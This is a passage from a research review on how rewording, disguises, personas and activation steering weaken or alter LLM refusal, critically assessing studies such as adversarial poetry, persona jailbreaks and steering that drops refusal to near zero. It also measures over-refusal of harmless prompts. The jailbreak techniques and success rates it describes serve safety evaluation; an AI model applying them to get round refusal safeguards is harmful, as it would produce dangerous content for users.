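In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly replaced, inserted or deleted characters at about 5% of positions in each request, and also tried adding random strings. They resubmitted each request 25 times with random changes, which goes beyond ordinary typing errors. Attack success rates on Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models rose by as much as 11 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. Changes inside the request generally worked better than added strings.

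False alarms build up over repeated attempts, so Vega and colleagues counted a request as successful only if the share of replies judged unsafe exceeded a threshold they set using human labels. Their figures still aren't comparable with the misspelling results, which come from a single attempt.

Rewriting the whole request can weaken refusal much more. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) used a program to turn 1,200 benchmark requests into verse, which raised the average attack success rate over 25 models from 8% to 43%. The increase varied widely between developers. DeepSeek's models went from 10% to 72%, OpenAI's from 1.8% to 8.7%, and Anthropic's from 2.1% to 5.2%. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) used more elaborate literary disguises on 31 models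 and reported a rise from about 4% to 55%. Both papers tested deliberate disguises, so their figures are a poor estimate of how much everyday changes in style would weaken refusal.

Deliberately distorting a request can also make a model look safer than it is, because the model may fail to understand the request. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) therefore sorted 10,500 replies into four classes instead of two. It counted 67% as safe, 12% as harmful compliance and 21% as comprehension failures. A few replies fitted none of these.

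The study also looked at 343 replies that were harmful under the request's original wording. Under three of the alterations, 242, 299 and 235 of them became comprehension failures, while only 67, 34 and 65 became safe. A test that recorded only whether the model complied would have shown a large improvement in safety each time.

That kind of protection may disappear when an operator installs a more capable model. When Xie and colleagues encoded their requests, seven of the eight models mostly produced nonsense, and their compliance rates fell. GPT-4o was better at decoding, and its compliance rose by 12 and 16 points on two of the four codes. Bisconti and colleagues suspect a similar effect with verse, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and other small models often refused more than larger models from the same developer. If they are right, an upgrade could raise the rate of unsafe replies even if users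 write exactly as before, and a monitor that reads only their text would not detect the increase.

### Is the judge reacting to the style?

All of these studies rely mainly on language models to judge the replies. A request for a news story usually gets a news story back, so a change in the measured success rate could come from how the judge scores the new style, even if the target model is no less safe.

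Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested this by holding the content of the replies constant. They took 100 replies that people had already labelled, half of them unsafe, and had a language model restyle each as bullet points, as news and as a story. Human annotators who had not seen the original labels gave the same label to at least 99% of the replies in every style, so the restyling had hardly affected how harmful the replies were.

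Four widely used safety judges were less consistent, especially on stories. The table's counts of flagged replies follow from the error rates Eiras and colleagues report.

| Judge | Unsafe replies missed, original style | Unsafe replies missed, as stories | Replies flagged out of 100, original style | Replies flagged out of 100, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 55 | 39 |
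| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 30 | 17 |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 55 | 47 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 54 | 58 |

The HarmBench judge missed 12 more of the 50 unsafe replies, which raised its miss rate by 24 percentage points. News style doubled the miss rate from 12% to 24%, and bullet points barely changed it.

The objection is right that judges react to style, but most of the errors here are in the wrong direction to explain the results. Three of the four judges flagged fewer replies when they were in story form, so a study that relied on one of those judges would underestimate how much a narrative style weakens refusal. The fourth, LLaMA Guard 3, flagged more, but only four more per hundred.

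Xiao and colleagues repeated their main comparison with two other judges, including the same version of LLaMA Guard. Both gave nearly the same pattern across models as GPT-4o had. All three judges could still share a bias towards calling Shakespearean replies unsafe, since Eiras and colleagues didn't test that style, but the bias would have to be very large to produce a rise of 29 points.

The 1.5-point rise for lists and the 1.3-point rise for slang are too small to tell apart from no effect, because the measured rate of harmful replies also depends on the judge model's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested twelve versions of the instructions with the same judge model. The measured rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across six models, superficial rewording of the instructions alone moved the rate by 10.8 points on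 average. Using the same instructions for the plain and the styled requests removes some of this uncertainty, but a judge may still treat the two kinds of reply differently.

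## Does refusal survive a persona?

A persona can make a model refuse more often or less often. In one experiment, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to about 3% of harmful requests without a persona, and to 41% when a fifty-word description told it to be low in conscientiousness. Most of the evidence comes from small open models and older commercial ones, so the direction of these effects is better established than their size.

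Researchers use "persona" for three things. An operator or user can assign the model a role, as in "You are a village baker". A user can speak from a role, as in "I'm a baker, and my dough won't rise". Researchers can also alter activity in the model's hidden layers so that it behaves like a certain character. Only the first two change the prompt, so a distance measure computed from the prompt's text would not detect the third.

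### Roles that weaken refusal

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) needed large amounts of hate speech to train programs that detect it, so in *PersonaHate* they asked three commercial models for hostile text about social groups, first directly and then through a persona. They counted refusals by searching the replies for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I apologize". In a larger run, six automatic judges labelled the replies that were not refusals.

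| Model | Refusals, direct request | Refusals, with persona | Non-refusals labelled hateful, larger run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96.2% | 29.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 79.9% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 87.7% | 4.3% |

The large fall for GPT-4o mini can't all be attributed to the persona, because the prompt also included instructions to act as a novelist, write a short monologue for the character, and treat the task as educational fiction. A creative format can weaken refusal even without a character, as the experiments with news stories and Shakespearean English showed.

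The persona figures may also come from a different set of prompts than the one reported. According to the paper, each condition used 3,400 prompts, but all three persona figures match, to the decimal, the refusal rates implied by the larger run of 155,380 prompts per model. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Half the prompts in the larger run asked for the character's *positive* views of a group, so if the figures do come from that run, the comparison is between hostile requests and a mixture that was half harmless. GPT-4o mini's refusal would still have weakened considerably, because even if it answered every harmless prompt, it must have answered at least 41% of the hostile ones. The smaller drops for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku could come almost entirely from the harmless half.

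A reply without a refusal phrase isn't necessarily unsafe compliance either. The judges labelled only about 4% of the non-refusals hateful. For GPT-4o mini, the paper also gives rates of 21.3% and 6.8% for personas from two sources, which can't average to 3.6% overall, so the true share is uncertain. By any of these figures, most of the replies were not hateful. Claude 3 Haiku still gave about 800 hateful replies, roughly one for every hundred prompts that asked for negative views.

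In a cleaner test, *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers wrote 25 personas based on the Big Five personality traits from psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), each as a system prompt of about fifty words. They sent about 380 harmful requests to four open models under each persona and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies.

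The average attack success rate ranged from 17.3% on Llama 3.1 8B to 31.6% on Gemma 3 27B. The persona low in conscientiousness had a much higher rate than average on every model, between 35% and 47%. On Llama, the persona high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness had a rate of 3.8%, close to the 3.3% without any persona. The ranking of personas was also similar across models, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. When a persona is given as text, then, its danger roughly follows the ordinary meaning of the words, so telling a model to be careless also weakens its refusals.

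Reasoning before answering didn't remove the problem. Two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models gave unsafe replies to 21.5% and 23.3% of the requests under a smaller set of ten personas. Adding five harmless example exchanges in character did help on some models. It cut the rate of unsafe replies from 31.6% to 2.8% on Gemma, but lowered it by only three to six percentage points on the two Qwen 3.5 models.

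### Roles that strengthen refusal

If a careless role weakens refusal, a careful one might strengthen it. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, as part of PRISM, a system that learns when to use a persona. They told models to act as a safety monitor who looks for potential harm in each request, and sent them 79 prompts from JailbreakBench. The refusal rate rose from 53.2% to 70.9%, an increase of 14 prompts.

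Hu and colleagues had a language model, by default the one under test, judge whether each reply was a refusal. This is better than searching for set phrases, but a small model may misjudge its own replies. They also ran their safety tests only on harmful prompts, so the extra refusals could come with more refusals of harmless requests, even though the full persona description warned against these.

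The safety monitor persona had no effect on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate that larger model's reasoning. They refused almost nothing under any persona. Hu and colleagues conclude that this extra training had erased the original models' refusal behaviour, so the persona had nothing to amplify.

### Is a persona a small change?

Whether refusal survives a persona depends on the persona's length and on what the role asks for. Hu and colleagues wrote each persona in several lengths. The full safety monitor description was about 150 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and the shortest version was a five-token label, "You are a safety monitor." The label alone raised refusal by 8.9 percentage points, half the gain from the full description. That ratio is rough because there were only 79 prompts, so the label added seven refusals and the full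 description fourteen.

Adding a page of role-play to a request changes more than its surface form. The role-play can be many times longer than the request, and it often changes what would count as a good answer. For example, a monologue in the voice of a bigoted character differs from a direct answer to a question.

Even a one-line role can indicate how careful the model should be, which a change of tense does not. "You are a safety monitor" implies that the model should be careful, and a description of a careless person implies that it shouldn't. A model that responds to these cues is following instructions, as its developers trained it to do. The persona studies are therefore weaker evidence that refusal depends on superficial wording than the past-tense experiments are. They are good evidence that a modest amount of text that itself contains no harmful request can change the rate of unsafe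 replies severalfold.

Assigned roles are usually in the system prompt, so a drift monitor that checks only users' messages will miss a change of role. For example, it won't detect that a company has replaced "You are a careful assistant" with "You are a carefree friend". It would miss a model upgrade for the same reason.

### When the user has the persona

A user who says "I'm a nurse" before asking about a drug gives the model information about why they are asking. If the claim is true, a different answer may be appropriate, but the model usually can't check. A change in the refusal rate is therefore harder to interpret when the persona belongs to the user than when it belongs to the model.

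Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, varied the user's personality. They had a small language model, Mistral 7B, play hostile users with 32 personalities, one for each combination of high and low scores on the Big Five. These simulated users held 6,300 conversations with seven models, including GPT-4o, and each conversation lasted at most five to seven turns. GPT-4o then judged whether any turn in a conversation had produced harmful content.

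Jindal and colleagues report significant differences between user personalities. But each simulated user knew the safety policy, was trying to get the model to break it, and wrote its own follow-up questions, so a blunt, insistent user and a subtle one will soon ask different things. The differences therefore reflect both who seems to be asking and what they ask. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the request the same and changing only how the user introduces themselves.

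### Personas over a long conversation

Jindal and colleagues also found that harm increased steadily as conversations went on. This may be partly because a conversation with more turns has more chances to contain a harmful one, and it's probably also partly because some users kept pressing the model to comply.

Refusal changed in the opposite direction in *Persistent Personas?* by Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), where no one was pressing the models to comply. They assigned eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews with the character, and others consisted of everyday tasks such as planning a trip. They then cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points and added a test question at each. The questions came from XSTest, a benchmark that pairs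 unsafe questions with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python script.

At the start of a conversation, models with a persona answered more of the unsafe questions than the same models without one, but also refused more of the harmless ones. As the conversation continued, they refused more of the unsafe questions, approaching the level of the models without a persona. Their answers to personality questionnaires also moved towards those of the models without a persona. The persona faded faster during everyday tasks than during interviews. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the original description, so the model returns to its default behaviour. Refusals of harmless questions didn't return to the default level as consistently, and they rose during the interviews.

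Most real conversations end long before this recovery is complete. The dialogues in the experiment were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. A test of a few turns, while the persona is still strong, is closer to what most users would see.

The counts also overstate the danger somewhat, because another language model scored whether each reply was a refusal, not whether it was useful to an attacker. One model playing the manager from the sitcom *The Office* was asked about attacking a politician, interpreted this as exposing him, and gave a harmless reply. XSTest's list of unsafe questions also includes one about what kind of drug crack is, and the answer to that can be found in any encyclopaedia.

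All this concerns a model moving towards its default persona. It would be more worrying if ordinary conversation gradually moved a model away from its default without anyone assigning it a role. The experiment wasn't designed to detect this, because it compared models with and without a persona at the same point in the conversation, and the gap between them could close even if both were moving. Jindal and colleagues found a rise in harm, but their simulated users were hostile, so their finding doesn't show whether ordinary conversation has this effect.

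Researchers might measure such drift with the "assistant axis", which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2026 and Zhong and Li (2026) reproduced on two small models in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. The axis is the average difference between a model's internal activity on prompts that bring out its default persona and on prompts that disrupt that persona. Researchers could track a model's position along this axis during ordinary conversations and check whether refusal weakens as it moves. Zhong and Li only compared the axis with other directions, so their work doesn't show how far normal use moves a model or whether such movement is dangerous.

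### Personas induced inside the model

Researchers use activation steering to induce a persona without a prompt. They record a model's internal activity on many examples that show a trait and many that show its opposite, and take the average difference as a vector **v** that points towards the trait. While the model answers, they replace the activity **h** in certain layers with **h** + α**v**, where α sets the strength. Li and colleagues did this with the same 25 personas they had written as prompts.

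| Model | Average attack success rate, prompted personas | Average attack success rate, steered personas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 28.9% | 3.5% |

On Llama, the persona high in conscientiousness and agreeableness was among the safest as a prompt but the most dangerous with steering, with attack success rates of 3.8% and 81.8%. To check whether the steering was simply stronger, Li and colleagues adjusted it until the persona was equally noticeable on harmless prompts, and the reversal remained. The persona low in conscientiousness didn't reverse, scoring 41.4% as a prompt and 29.5% with steering. At a quarter of the usual strength, steering was less dangerous on average than prompting, but the ranking of the personas was still nearly reversed.

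Their explanation builds on earlier research that found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusal. In Llama, the vector for conscientiousness points partly away from that direction, so steering the model towards conscientiousness also steers it away from refusing. The vector may capture a tendency to complete tasks thoroughly, including harmful ones, though the study doesn't establish this. A written description works differently because the model interprets the words, and "conscientious" in ordinary English implies following rules. Internal measurements support this distinction, since steering produced activity that barely resembled what the prompts produced at the layers most important for safety.

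The explanation holds best for single traits on Llama. On Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B, it hardly mattered which persona the researchers induced. The reversal appeared again in a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where the same cooperative persona reached 60%, but not in another reasoning model of the same size.

Zhong and Li asked where in the model a persona interferes with refusal. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards a compliant persona at layer 20 of 32, and its refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. But the model complied in only 42% of its replies, and another 56% were incoherent or leaked only fragments.

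Zhong and Li then tried to restore refusal. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14, before the persona, raised refusals to only 2.6%, while adding it at layer 22 raised them to 42.8%. Removing the persona direction at layer 22 restored them to 85.9%, and removing a random direction there had no effect. A similar pattern appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B. Zhong and Li conclude that the model had already computed a signal to refuse, and that the persona stopped this signal from reaching the output. The persona and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, so the persona direction wasn't simply the refusal direction reversed.

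Removing the persona direction at layer 20 had the most striking effect, restoring refusals to 96.8%, but it largely cancelled the addition just made at that same layer. The result at layer 22 is better evidence, because two more layers had processed the altered activity by then.

The experiment's design also limits what we can conclude about personas in prompts. Steering at layer 20 can't affect earlier layers as the model processes the request, so any refusal signal they compute survives until layer 20. A persona written in the prompt is present from the first layer and could weaken the signal as it forms. The experiment shows that interfering at layer 20 is enough to prevent a refusal in these two small models, but it doesn't show that a sentence such as "You are a carefree friend" works the same way.

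## How much does ordinary rewording change refusal?

Rewording a harmful request without trying to disguise it usually changes a model's average rate of unsafe replies by only a few percentage points. Replies to individual requests are much less stable. In a controlled test of five models, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the requests got a safe reply in their canonical wording and an unsafe one in at least one of four other wordings. Harmless requests also switch from an answer to a refusal, at broadly similar rates.

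### Five wordings of each request

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, HarmBench and AdvBench. They fixed five wordings of each in advance and sent every model the same text. With a harmless request in place of a harmful one, the wordings would look like this:

| Wording | How the researchers produced it | Harmless equivalent |
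|---|---|---|
| Original | Copied from the benchmark | "Explain how to bake rye bread" |
| Paraphrase | Machine translation into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back | "Describe the way to bake rye bread" |
| Chinese | Machine translation | The same sentence in Chinese |
| Mixed | A program that put the noun phrases of the English sentence into Chinese | "Explain how to bake 黑麦面包" |
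| Indirect | A language model, DeepSeek-V3 | "What would someone need to know to bake rye bread?" |

They used translation software where they could because it doesn't refuse. A safety-trained model often refuses to rephrase a harmful request, or distorts it, which would have biased the selection of rewordings.

Each model answered each prompt at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies. A person who labelled 185 of the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts mostly agreed with them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86 for unsafe compliance. It stayed above 0.8 for the Chinese and mixed prompts.

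The judge also checked whether each rewording still asked for the same thing as the original. About 92% of the paraphrases and 94% of the Chinese and mixed versions passed. Only 82% of the indirect versions did, because some had softened the request into an abstract question. Leaving out the rewordings that failed hardly changed the results.

The table gives the percentage of the 370 requests that got an unsafe reply.

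| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect | Unsafe in at least one wording | Safe in the original, unsafe in another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 16.8 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 12.4 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 20.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 27.8 | 13.0 |
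| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 25.1 | 6.2 |

Across four rewordings and five models, six of the 20 comparisons with the original showed a statistically significant change in the rate of unsafe replies after correction for multiple tests. Five were decreases, and the only increase was on GPT-4o mini in Chinese. The paraphrase, which is the closest of the four to what an English-speaking user might do without thinking, changed the rate by less than two percentage points on four models and lowered it by about five on DeepSeek-V3. None of the rewordings had an effect close to that of twenty past-tense attempts on GPT-4o.

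The statistical test could easily have missed modest effects. It considers only the requests whose outcome changed, and compares how many changed in each direction. In a typical comparison, the outcome changed for 26 of the 370 requests, which is so few that the test reliably detects only splits at least as uneven as about 20 to 6.

### How an average hides the switches

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in one wording and 90 of the same 100 in another. It may still have treated many of them differently:

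| | Refused in wording B | Answered in wording B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused in wording A** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| **Answered in wording A** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Sixteen requests have switched between refusal and answer, eight in each direction, so the average refusal rate is 90% with both wordings. The statistical test compares the number of switches in each direction, so it would show no difference. But a user who tries both wordings gets answers to 18 requests, almost twice as many as with either wording alone.

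Gemini 2.5 Flash gave unsafe replies to 56 of the 370 requests in the original wording, 56 in Chinese and 56 in the mixed version. In each of the 20 comparisons, at least six requests switched between safe and unsafe replies. Because the Chinese and mixed totals each equal the original total, at least three requests must have switched in each direction for each version. Across all four rewordings, 20 requests that got safe replies in the original wording got unsafe ones.

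For GPT-4o, a tester who used only the canonical wording would have found 20 requests with unsafe replies. The five wordings together found 46.

### Chance or wording?

Some of these switches might come from randomness in a model's output rather than from the wording. Zhou and colleagues checked this by sending each request five times in its original wording to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. Almost all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated replies differed in their text, but none of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe on either model. With that many requests, the true rate of such changes is probably below 1%, compared with 9.2% and 6.2% when the wording varied.

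They also argue that failures can't be independent across wordings, because independent failures at these rates would have produced far more requests with at least one unsafe reply. This is weaker evidence than the repeat test, which separates the effect of wording from chance. Repeats of a single wording would also tend to fail on the same requests, because the model is closer to complying with some requests than with others.

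The researchers didn't run it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the most switches. That model's figures are also harder to interpret. When the requests were in Chinese, its refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 58.6%, but its rate of unsafe replies also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%. So at least 33.6% of its replies to the Chinese requests neither refused nor gave usable harmful content, compared with at least 13.7% for the original wording. The researchers limited every reply to 256 tokens, which can cut off an answer before the harmful part, so some of this model's switches may depend on where the reply was cut off.

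A rate of zero for repeats is also surprisingly low. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts five times each to four small open models at temperature 0. Depending on the model, between 5% and 12% of the prompts got replies with different labels.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. Larsen used three labels (refusal, partial compliance and full compliance), so a shift from refusal to partial compliance counted as a change. His judge also sometimes gave identical replies different labels, which accounted for at least nine of the 81 changes on Qwen 2.5 7B. His prompts included 112 requests about copyrighted material, which were by far the least stable, and none of the four harm categories in Zhou and colleagues' set covers copyright. Zhou and colleagues' result of zero is therefore believable for the two models they checked, but other models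 and other kinds of request may well vary more.

In Larsen's test, the share of prompts whose labels changed rose to between 13% and 24% at temperature 1. A model deployed at such a temperature will sometimes switch between refusing and complying even when the wording stays the same, and rewording will cause more switches.

### Harmless requests switch too

Rewording can also make a model refuse harmless requests. If it only weakened safety training, models should refuse these requests no more often than before. Zhou and colleagues reworded the 250 safe prompts in XSTest in the same four ways and counted the prompts that a model answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other. These made up 6% for each of the two GPT models, 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18% for DeepSeek-V3.

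Rewording therefore makes refusal less predictable for both harmless and harmful prompts. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, new refusals of harmless prompts were more common than new unsafe replies to harmful ones, but the two sets of prompts cover different topics, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. XSTest's prompts are also written to sound dangerous, and everyday questions, such as those about bread, would presumably switch to refusals much less often. The researchers report no repeat test for the harmless prompts either, so chance may explain some of these refusals.

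Rewording can greatly change refusal rates on questions that people really ask. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) looked at requests for recommendations of restaurants, doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisory firms. In one of the study's three set-ups, requests for a list were never refused, but requests that asked for advice or about trust had refusal rates between 64% and 84% for doctors and nursing homes. The average refusal rate for doctors was 31%, which doesn't show how much refusal varied with phrasing. These phrasings aren't perfect paraphrases, since asking whom to trust with a relative's care invites more caution than asking for names.

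Replacing a single word can change whether a model refuses. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) collected harmless prompts that eight small and medium-sized open models had refused. They replaced one word in each prompt with a harmless-sounding synonym, and a separate judge confirmed that the meaning was the same. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most two points, so chance variation in prompts selected for being refused doesn't fully explain the drop. The researchers used the models' internal activity to choose which word to replace, so a user who happens to swap a word will usually have less effect.

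Rewording can also affect separate safety filters. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied six open safety classifiers, also called guard models, and found that paraphrases with the same meaning could change their scores a great deal. Extra training on sets of paraphrases reduced this variation by about 58% and raised accuracy on safety benchmarks by about 2.5% on average.

### How many wordings does a test need?

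Zhou and colleagues took all the requests that had received an unsafe reply in any wording and calculated what share of them a tester would find, on average, with one, two, three or four randomly chosen wordings instead of all five. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 5.8% of requests in an average wording and to 12.4% in at least one wording, so a tester using a single wording would find an average of 47% of the known cases.

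Averaged over the five models, one wording found about 53%, two found 73%, three found 85% and four found 93%. The figure for one wording ranged from 37% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 68% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The canonical wording did slightly better than a random choice, finding about 58% on average, based on the rates in the table.

These percentages are useful for planning a test, but "three wordings find 85%" is not a general rule. Five wordings find 100% only because the total counts just the cases found with those five, and a sixth would probably reveal more. The past-tense results suggest that one well-chosen addition could reveal many more. The wordings also resemble each other more than five random choices would, since three of the four rewordings came from the same machine-translation tools and two of those involved Chinese. Zhou and colleagues found that the indirect version, which didn't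 use those tools, exposed new unsafe replies by itself for between 1.1% and 4.6% of requests on the three models for which they give figures. They don't report how many requests became unsafe under the English paraphrase alone, which would be the best estimate for everyday rewording.

None of the five models is recent, and better evidence on newer ones is scarce. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compares models' scores on fixed safety benchmarks with their scores on newly generated harmful prompts. GPT-5 gave safe replies to 96.9% of the new prompts and Claude 4.5 to 93.2%, both close to their scores on the fixed benchmarks. Grok 4 dropped from 97.0% to 68.6%, and Gemini 3 from 93.1% to 55.5%.

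The paper's abstract attributes failures like these to "semantically equivalent rephrasings", but its experiment doesn't isolate rephrasing. The new prompts are different requests, and the selection procedure favoured difficult prompts on which models disagreed. The fixed score also averages refusal tests with tests of offensive language in replies. The results give good reason to distrust a high score on a familiar list, but they don't show how much of a drop comes from wording.

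### Contradictory refusals in ParaGuard

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built ParaGuard, a much larger set of paraphrases of harmless prompts. They took 2,000 prompts from three over-refusal benchmarks and generated five variants of each by changing words, making the tone more or less formal, softening or hardening keywords, or rewriting the sentence. About 10,000 prompts remained after automatic filtering, and the prompts in each cluster were supposed to share one intent.

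They sent these prompts to nine models at temperature 0, with the same safety instruction around each one. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry", "can't" or "not allowed". This rule is crude, because a helpful answer can also contain these phrases. When Zhou and colleagues tried a similar phrase-matching program on their own data, it missed most of the refusals that avoided stock phrases.

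Anonto and colleagues wanted to measure how often a refusal contradicts the model's treatment of similar prompts. For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. They gave each pair a confusion score:

score = 0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Token drift is the average distance between the embeddings of corresponding word fragments in the two prompts. Probability shift is the average difference between the probabilities the model assigns to those fragments. Perplexity contrast is the difference in how predictable each whole prompt is to the model, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

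A refused prompt's Confusion Index is the average of its five scores. For a whole model, the researchers report the mean index, the Confusion Rate (the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75) and the Confusion Depth (the standard deviation of the index).

| Model | Prompts refused | Mean Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% | 0.028 |
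| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.9% | 0.029 |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% | 0.030 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% | 0.031 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 0.715 | 20.7% | 0.040 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% | 0.033 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% | 0.035 |

Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, but 204 of Mistral's refusals passed the confusion threshold of 0.75 and only two of Qwen's did. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models can refuse equally often while one contradicts itself far more. That may be true, but the hundredfold difference comes mostly from the threshold. The mean indices are fairly close, at 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen. Mistral's mean is just below the threshold, so many of its refusals pass, while Qwen's is more than two standard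 deviations below it.

It's also unclear whether a high score indicates a contradiction. The score rises as the model represents the two prompts more differently. The clearest contradiction would be refusing one prompt and accepting another that the model represents almost identically, but that would score near zero. The five accepted prompts can also come from anywhere in the collection, so they may not be paraphrases of the refused prompt. Counting the clusters that contain both an acceptance and a refusal would have been easier to interpret.

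The researchers also report that confusion is lowest among risky-looking prompts and highest among safe, close paraphrases, but this rests on very few refusals. Among close paraphrases with low apparent risk and many shared words, 19 of 32 refusals passed the threshold, compared with five of 18 among riskier-looking ones with few shared words. The proportion was almost as low among low-risk paraphrases with few shared words, at three of 11, so shared vocabulary explains these numbers at least as well as risk does.

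### What the similarity threshold guarantees

ParaGuard's claim to find contradictions depends on its paraphrases meaning the same thing. To check this, Anonto and colleagues embedded each variant and its source prompt with a sentence encoder, MiniLM-L6-v2, and kept the variants whose cosine similarity to the source was at least 0.60. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

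That threshold removes most variants that are about a different subject, but it's too low to guarantee the same meaning. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared the encoder's scores with human ratings of 1,379 sentence pairs. For pairs scoring between 0.6 and 0.7, the median human rating corresponded to "roughly equivalent but differ in important information". A difference of that kind can make a safe request dangerous.

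Raising the threshold wouldn't fix this. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a working program meant to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed its meaning. The program used the same cut-off of 0.60, though with a different encoder. It missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning, each of which scored above 0.83. One edit, which scored 0.96, changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it.

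Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase often changes most of the words. A stricter similarity threshold would therefore tend to discard free paraphrases before reversals. Frias tested nine encoder set-ups, and the best two distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both shared the same number of words with the original. But no single threshold worked reliably across his examples. His test sets were small, and they don't provide an error rate for ParaGuard. Most of ParaGuard's variants probably keep their intent, because the researchers generated them for that purpose, but the similarity score adds little evidence that they do.

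The safety filter leaves a similar gap. It kept only variants with an automatic risk score between 0.30 and 0.70, excluding prompts that looked clearly harmless or clearly dangerous. That range suits a study of borderline refusals, but a variant with hardened keywords might still have become a request that a model should refuse. Zhou and colleagues use a better check, which is to ask a judge directly whether the intent survived. Human review of a few hundred ParaGuard pairs would also show how many of its apparent contradictions are real.

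## Why does a model refuse one wording and answer another?

Researchers have proposed three explanations. The model's refusal training may have lacked examples of the wording. The model may have learned to refuse cues that usually accompany harm, and so miss harmful requests that lack them. Or it may represent the request as harmful internally but still not refuse. Each explanation has some support, and more than one may be true of the same model. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and only part of it concerns the past tense.

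### Missing training examples

Andriushchenko and Flammarion believe past-tense requests succeed mainly because they fall outside the range of examples used in refusal training. They class the failure as what earlier researchers called mismatched generalisation, in which refusal training doesn't carry over to some ways of writing a request, such as encoded text.

Their main evidence is that training on past-tense refusals repaired GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the other explanations are also consistent with this repair. If the model had been relying on superficial cues, for example, the new refusals could have taught it more cues. The repair shows that data can help, but not why the model failed.

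A lack of past-tense examples might also explain why putting requests in the future tense broke refusal less often than putting them in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, but they didn't check this. Counting the tenses in a public dataset, such as the one used to train the OLMo models, would be a first step.

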